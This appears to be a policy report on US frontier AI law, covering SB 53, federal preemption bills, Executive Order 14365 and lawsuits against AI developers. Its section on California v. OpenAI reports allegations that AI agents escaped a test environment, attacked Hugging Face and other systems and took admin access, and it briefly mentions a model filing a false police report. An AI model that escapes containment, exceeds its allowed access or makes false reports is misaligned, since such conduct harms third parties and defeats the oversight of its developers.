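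Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards against misbehavior by such a model, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

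The Midas Project could argue its case only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific commitment. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise merely to apply "appropriate safeguards". SB 53 thus gives companies a legal reason to write vaguely, and its requirement to describe thresholds and safeguards only partly offsets this. Pressure from customers, investors and other developers may do more to keep the documents specific.

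### California v. OpenAI

California's most important case against a frontier developer so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance.

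The cover does not list SB 53, whose rules for developers begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code, according to LegiScan. SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute.

According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents were supposed to hack, but only inside a test. KQED reported that nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

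Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint states that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The claim that OpenAI misled people is based on the allegation that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The nuisance claim is based on the danger to everyone else with a computer on the internet.

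The complaint also describes incidents discovered later, including intrusions into foreign government databases containing health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

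In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that Bonta seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The latter claim contradicts the complaint's account of the subpoenas.

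The point about other labs has some support, since OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if every lab knew that agents might escape, Bonta can argue that OpenAI should have prepared for it. The reply also doesn't settle whether OpenAI's public assurances about its testing were true. The state could win on that question even if other companies had been just as careless.

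The choice of laws probably reflects the limits of SB 53. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so it would not count as a critical safety incident under the rule on loss of control. The rule on deceptive models fits better, but the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the attorney general can also seek only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while a judge in a nuisance case could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

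States without frontier laws have taken similar steps. In early August 2026, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida had already sued the company in June over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, including children. A state can therefore pursue a frontier developer without a frontier law, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

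On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs suing under that law must show that they lost money or property, and the companies are likely to dispute that the nonprofits did before a court considers whether the companies' models are safe.

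## How has Congress tried to override state AI laws, and what would each bill leave standing?

Members of Congress have tried several times since May 2025 to override state AI laws, and every attempt so far has failed or stalled. The first would have stopped states from regulating AI and put almost nothing in place of their laws. Later bills would override state laws but also set federal rules for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would displace far fewer state laws than the 2025 proposal, but would do so permanently.

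### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could not have enforced laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. They could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use, and laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. The moratorium would have covered much more than frontier models, because an automated decision system can be as simple as software that scores loan applications.

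Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. But Senate rules let members strike provisions that have little to do with federal money. The Senate's version therefore made the moratorium a condition of funding. A state that wanted part of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents feared the wording also endangered states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband program. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, assumed that either chamber's version would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. It recommended federal minimum standards instead.

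Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then negotiated a five-year version. It spared some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise collapsed.

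In November, supporters tried again to override state AI laws, this time by adding a provision to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 20, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) wrote to Democratic colleagues that President Trump had endorsed the plan, and urged them to oppose the whole defense bill if it included the provision. That attempt failed too, and in December Trump pursued the goal through Executive Order 14365 instead.

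### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress pass a bill to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions on AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in the states with the strictest AI laws criticized it. It also conflicted with laws that Republican states had passed.

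The same month, Blackburn released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes it as the first legislative text for a federal AI framework, covering consumer safety, protections for children, online platform liability, and intellectual property. The draft would have limited state regulation of AI development while preserving some of the states' consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. House Democrats answered with the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards (GUARDRAILS) Act.

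Blackburn's draft changed the debate by offering the public some federal protection in exchange for the state laws it would override, and by treating the development of AI separately from its use. The next proposal did both in much more detail.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but accepted real federal duties for developers. Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI companies, agreed to give up state laws on AI development for three years.

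Many of the draft's federal requirements copy the state laws, including the requirement that developers publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI by California's deadlines. Unlike California's law, the draft would count a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, but would not count a model deceiving its developers.

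The draft goes further than the states on audits. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company had complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate, while an Illinois auditor checks only compliance. CAISI would write the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, the minimum content of an audit, and when an auditor loses its license.

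Bullock considers this rulemaking power the draft's biggest advantage over the state laws. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks, so it could reject a framework as thin as xAI's, which California cannot do. The Illinois law gives the state no explicit power to write such rules, so auditors will have little guidance beyond phrases like "generally accepted auditing standards".

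The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a report filed 30 days late could lead to a penalty of up to $30 million. It is uncertain how this compares with the states' penalties, because their laws do not make clear how to count a violation that continues for days.

Bullock also found two weaknesses on the federal side. CAISI could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also protect only whistleblowers who report violations of federal law, leaving out an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no federal law. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both.

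The preemption clause drew most of the opposition. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the bill takes the current floor "and turns it into a federal ceiling". On June 16 more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans.

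### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, three House members from each party, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a shorter bill that kept the parts about frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and lists no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release. A large frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

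Unlike the state laws, the bill uses spending to help define a large developer. A start-up that had earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion would qualify under the bill but fall short of the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. However, the government could only raise, not lower, the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

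The bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security rather than to CAISI. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. These incidents include any theft of model weights, any loss of control, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company in the earlier example, whose weights intruders copied on March 1, would have to report the theft by March 4, even if no one had died.

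Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Only very large developers would need a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Precautions would meet that standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No established method exists for that calculation, which would require the organization to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

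The company would still choose and pay its auditor, but the auditor would have less room to be lenient than in Illinois. At least every six months, the auditor would send its assessment to the under secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the auditor would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The auditor could lose its license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which removes much of the legal risk that might otherwise keep auditors careful.

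The penalty is still $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who sign up for the incident reports could sue to collect it. The bill lists which violations of its verification rules carry a fine, and failing to carry out the auditor's recommendations is not clearly one of them. The gap that Bullock found in June therefore remains, except when the danger is urgent.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. These orders would become the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so an administration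 could not turn to export controls instead, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits related to that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The bill expressly protects laws that apply to everyone, most rules for people who use AI, laws protecting minors from AI, and rules on what state governments buy.

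This is close to what Bullock had called one-to-one preemption, in which the states give up only the kinds of rules that the federal government adopts. Bullock thought such a trade would win over most of the draft's critics among AI safety advocates. Section 9 is narrower than the June draft's preemption but worse for the states in one respect, because it has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

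Section 9 also has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. If section 9 displaces California's SB 53, the leading companies would have no legal duty to publish a safety framework for most of that year. Congress could close this gap with one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

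### How the wording decides what survives

Congress can choose among several standard verbs when it preempts state law, and small differences between them matter. Suppose a federal law preempts state rules on the development of AI models, and a state then bars landlords from using tenant-screening software unless the company that trained the underlying model excluded data on race.

If Congress preempts every law "relating to" AI development, it will preempt this state law. Courts read "relating to" to cover any law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it, and this law refers to training.

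If Congress preempts only a law that "expressly regulates" AI development, the state law probably survives, because its text regulates landlords. The phrase comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, and it directs courts to look at the text of the state law.

The June draft uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which falls between the two and which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever the legislature calls it. A landlord can obey this law only if a developer has trained a model in a certain way, so a court might well treat the law as a rule about training.

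Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2012. A federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for the operation of slaughterhouses. California banned, among other things, the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in other ways.

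Under the same reasoning, federal law could preempt a state law that bans the sale of AI products unless developers train them as the state requires. But the precedent is not a perfect fit, because the federal meat law covered any requirement "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which is broader than "specifically regulating". The June draft also expressly protects state laws on what happens after a model's release. And a slaughterhouse could comply with California's ban only by changing how it handled pigs, while a chatbot company can often comply with a state law by adding a filter or an age check, without changing the model.

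The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by listing the three subjects that states would lose, but it creates another by not defining "new". A new obligation could be one that a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case the three existing frontier laws would survive. It could also be one that goes beyond what federal law requires, in which case states could keep duties that match the federal ones. The bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that its sponsors meant to reach existing laws. Trahan's summary also suggests this, but a judge who relied on the text alone might disagree.

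### Three state laws under four federal rules

The following table shows how the 2025 moratorium as the House passed it, the two Obernolte–Trahan texts and a federal floor would each affect three state laws. The laws are SB 53; a typical child-safety law, which requires companies to keep their chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves; and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI with lighter requirements. The floor is a hypothetical in which Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act's duties but lets states exceed them.

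| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked for ten years | Mostly displaced for three years | Probably displaced for good; a court must interpret "new" | Survives where it is stricter |
| Child-safety chatbot law | Blocked for ten years | A court must decide | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado SB 189 | Blocked for ten years | Probably displaced, at least in part; a court must decide how much | Survives | Survives |

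SB 53 is the kind of law that all of these bills address, but parts of it could survive. Under the June draft, California could argue that a report about a model already on sale concerns the model's use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state could probably keep its whistleblower protections, because they govern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses. No federal rule in the bill would replace them. CalCompute, the state's planned computing cluster, would survive under all of the bills because it places no duty on developers.

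Under a federal floor, companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter. The state could keep its whistleblower rules and add stricter duties later.

Whether the chatbot law would survive the June draft depends on how a company can comply. If a filter that blocks certain replies is enough, the law regulates a product after release and should survive. If only retraining works, *Harris* suggests that the law is a rule about development. A judge might need evidence from engineers to decide, and the answer could change as filters improve. Under the five-year compromise of 2025, the test would have been whether the law put an undue burden on AI. The FRONTIER Act would leave the law standing because it protects state laws on minors and AI, without the condition it attaches to other state rules on use.

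Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly preempt SB 189. He may be too confident, since the draft's definition of a developer leaves out firms that build hiring or lending tools on someone else's model. Colorado could argue that its law regulates those tools and the employers and banks that use them. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt SB 189 because discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk.

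Future laws may matter more than any of these three. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating model development through about 2029, when Bullock expects more capable models to create demand for stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act leaves states more room than its sponsors may have intended. Section 9(b) does not seem to forbid a state duty to take reasonable care before releasing a model, like the one in SB 1047, because that duty is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. A developer could still argue that the duty conflicts with the federal system if a licensed auditor had found its model acceptable.

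All four federal rules would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so none would end California's lawsuit against OpenAI to the extent that it relies on those laws.

### Federal duties of care and bans

By September 2026, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California's governor had vetoed a similar duty two years earlier. Overriding state laws harms the public less when the federal rule is strict, but states would still be unable to act if federal officials failed to enforce that rule.

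Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop some AI development altogether, whereas the Obernolte–Trahan bills address who should supervise companies as they build more capable models. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress.

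### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm alert published two weeks later, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. These totals are not final, as they leave out ten House seats and one Senate seat. The alert also dates the count to November 1, two days before the election, which must be a mistake.

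On those numbers, Democrats can pass a bill in the House alone, but in the Senate they need five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They also need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if everyone votes, Democrats would need 34 votes beyond their own in the House and 12 in the Senate. Republicans required preemption in exchange for their support in June, and Trump may still require it for his signature, since the White House asked for it in March. But Democrats can now also keep any preemption bill from reaching the president, and the state laws stay in force if nothing passes.

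On December 1, Trahan (2026) promised in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order a company to fix specific problems, or pause a model, if the company had not done enough to reduce catastrophic risk. That would close the enforcement gap in both earlier texts. Trahan now calls the original bill's safety and transparency rules the minimum for any serious proposal, and she credits the state laws with giving Congress a blueprint.

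Other Democrats may prefer to start over. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that the party was split between compromise and more sweeping regulation, and that a House Democratic panel was already considering what to pass if the party won. According to Bullock, that panel said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios predicted at the time that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework, not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

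Democrats do not need the president's agreement for some of their plans. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how developers test their models before release and how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its work.

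## Can the president and federal agencies override state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot override a state law by executive order alone. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it has no force against a state unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international judgment could not displace Texas's limits on repeated appeals. Federal agencies can displace some state laws, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

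Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, mostly works within these limits. It tells agencies to use lawsuits, grant conditions and their existing powers against state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", but it does not declare any state law void. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, argues that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. It singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

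| Instruction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | No sign of a published list |
| Commerce Department: deny listed states some leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No state appears to have lost money |
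| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; apparently not final |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Apparently waiting for the list |

The order also directed White House advisers to recommend legislation that would exempt state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, and laws on states' own use of AI. The White House made its recommendation in March 2026. The order's exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from challenging a child-safety law.

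### The task force and the Colorado lawsuit

The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a group led by the attorney general or a designee, with members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office, and other offices. To have a state law struck down, the department must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or a valid regulation, because a judge cannot strike it down just for conflicting with the president's policy.

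Colorado's law was an obvious first target because the state's leaders had doubts about it. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Employers would have needed risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

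The act was supposed to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 Polis called a special session of the legislature, partly to fix the act, but legislators only delayed it until June 30, 2026. State Attorney General Philip Weiser said in August 2025 that the act was "really problematic" and needed fixing, a remark that xAI (2026) later quoted in its complaint against him.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the company's arguments: that the act violated the First Amendment, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the case. It was the first time the Justice Department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

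The Justice Department (2026) claimed that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

Suppose a bank's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, although nobody designed it to treat the two groups differently. The department is concerned that the bank or the model's developer would close the gap by adjusting scores by race, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

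The first objection is hard to reconcile with existing law. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal employment law has restricted practices that disadvantage a racial group without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. The Supreme Court allowed similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. A company can also reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by removing an input that does little to predict whether people repay loans.

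The objection to the exemption is stronger because the Court has become much more skeptical of using race to make up for past discrimination in society. But the exemption didn't require anyone to discriminate, and other civil rights laws would still have applied. A court could also have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

Neither objection depends on preemption or on the executive order. The department could have made both if Trump had never signed the order.

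### How Colorado replaced its law without a ruling

On the day the department moved to intervene, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to pause the case, StateScoop reported. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) cites the parties' agreement and the cost of litigation, among other reasons, and takes no position on whether the act is constitutional.

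The order barred Weiser from opening investigations or enforcing the act over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block enforcement while the case continues, and xAI does not have to request it until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law. The order also covers any replacement for the act passed in the same legislative session.

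Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The new law mainly requires transparency and gives consumers some rights. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Companies may still dislike a provision that bars a business from using a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology to another company, Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

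The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado published draft rules on August 11, 2026, and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm blog. The draft would define "materially influences" and set standards for human review of automated decisions.

If the state adopted final rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to request an injunction. If the judge denied the request on March 1, the attorney general could act only on violations after March 15. Companies could therefore break the law for its first ten weeks without risking state enforcement, even though no judge had found anything wrong with it.

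No court appears to have ruled on whether either Colorado law is constitutional as of early December 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed the case as ongoing in June.

xAI's lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado's leaders already wanted, though it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the suit. When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill that session to amend the act, and five weeks later Governor Polis signed a replacement. But a working group he had set up had already delivered a draft in March, and legislators had to act before the session ended in mid-May if they wanted to change the old act before it took effect in June. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, also thought the first law had gone too far. "It was pretty aggressive", he told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation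 bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The same pressure has had less effect in states whose leaders support their AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law seven months later. Legislators had introduced around 1,400 AI bills nationwide by July 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a filing by a privacy group that opposes the administration's approach. Most such bills fail, so the count shows only that the order hasn't stopped legislators from introducing them.

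States have also won the early rounds of xAI's other lawsuits. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported. On September 4 a judge refused to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) attributes the Minnesota decision mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

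### The list of "onerous" laws and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list would have no legal effect on its own. Companies would still have to obey a state law that the department called onerous. But two other parts of the order depend on the list. Without it, the department cannot tell which states should lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline never starts.

Under the order, the list must include any law that makes AI models alter "truthful outputs" and any law that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could include the frontier laws, since they mostly require companies to publish and report information. The department may also have political reasons to hesitate. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders about the proposed moratorium in June 2025, and EPIC cites their letter as evidence of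 opposition in the president's party.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 and which was already part of the fight over the 2025 moratorium. The order targets only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states pay to build networks. It also calls for every agency to consider attaching a condition to its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law would have to promise not to enforce it during the grant.

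Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition to federal funding only if a statute lets it. The condition must also satisfy constitutional limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that a condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, must relate to the program's purpose, and must not coerce the states or violate another part of the Constitution.

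The Court first found a grant condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their federal Medicaid money. That money made up over 10 percent of an average state's budget, while South Dakota had risked less than half of 1 percent of its budget in *Dole*.

The states' best argument against the BEAD condition is probably that they had no clear notice of it. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the program, and states planned their networks before Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department could reply that a state can still turn down the leftover money once it knows the terms. That would address the surprise, but the department would still have to show that the statute lets it impose the condition.

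The condition's connection to broadband is also weak. The order requires the department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. That argument might hold for a law that made networks harder to run, but it is much less convincing for California's requirement to publish a safety framework, which has no obvious effect on whether a rural county gets fiber.

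States would have more trouble showing coercion. If a state with a $60 billion annual budget lost $300 million in leftover broadband money, the loss would equal 0.5 percent of one year's budget, much closer to the share at stake in *Dole* than in *NFIB*. The threat could still influence a legislature that wanted the money, whether or not the condition would survive in court.

### Why the FCC would need more authority

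The order's FCC provision most directly threatens the frontier laws, because a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models would cover the same subjects as SB 53. But the order only directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt such a standard.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to preempt state law unless Congress has given it authority over the subject. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio. A company that trains a model in its own data center is not obviously providing a communications service, even if its customers use the model over the internet.

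The FCC has lost a similar case. After it gave up most of its regulation of broadband providers, it tried to stop states from adopting net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat internet traffic equally. A federal appeals court ruled in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the FCC could not impose this blanket ban because it had not identified any legal authority for it. The FCC would probably have an even harder time blocking state AI laws, because it has never regulated AI models.

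### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has a better starting point because section 5 of the FTC Act already bars deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, it released a proposed policy statement on how that ban applies to AI. The commissioners approved the notice 2–0 (FTC, 2026) and took comments until July 31.

*FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarizes the FTC's argument. AI companies lead customers to believe that their products will try to answer accurately and do what users ask. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive them. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. The FTC adds that obeying a state law is no excuse for deception, and that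 a state law requiring deception would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The statement's main example is Colorado. According to the statement, even the state's replacement law could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, which would give the companies a reason to alter their models' answers.

The FTC's own solution to the deception problem weakens its case for preemption, because a company can avoid deceiving customers by telling them clearly what its model is designed to do. If a lender's software carries a prominent notice that the developer adjusted its scores to comply with Colorado law, the developer may be able to obey both governments, which would make a real conflict much harder to show. Arnold & Porter cautions that it is unclear whether such a notice would satisfy the FTC, which wants disclosures that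 change what customers expect.

The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of section 5 because it encourages changes that companies would find hard to explain. That argument is harder to make about a law like section 5, which bans deception in general and does not mention AI. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, notes that section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law. Courts have long let states also regulate deceptive practices, unless the state and federal rules cannot coexist.

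Another problem is that a policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law but does not bind the states or the courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that federal drug labeling rules preempted state lawsuits.

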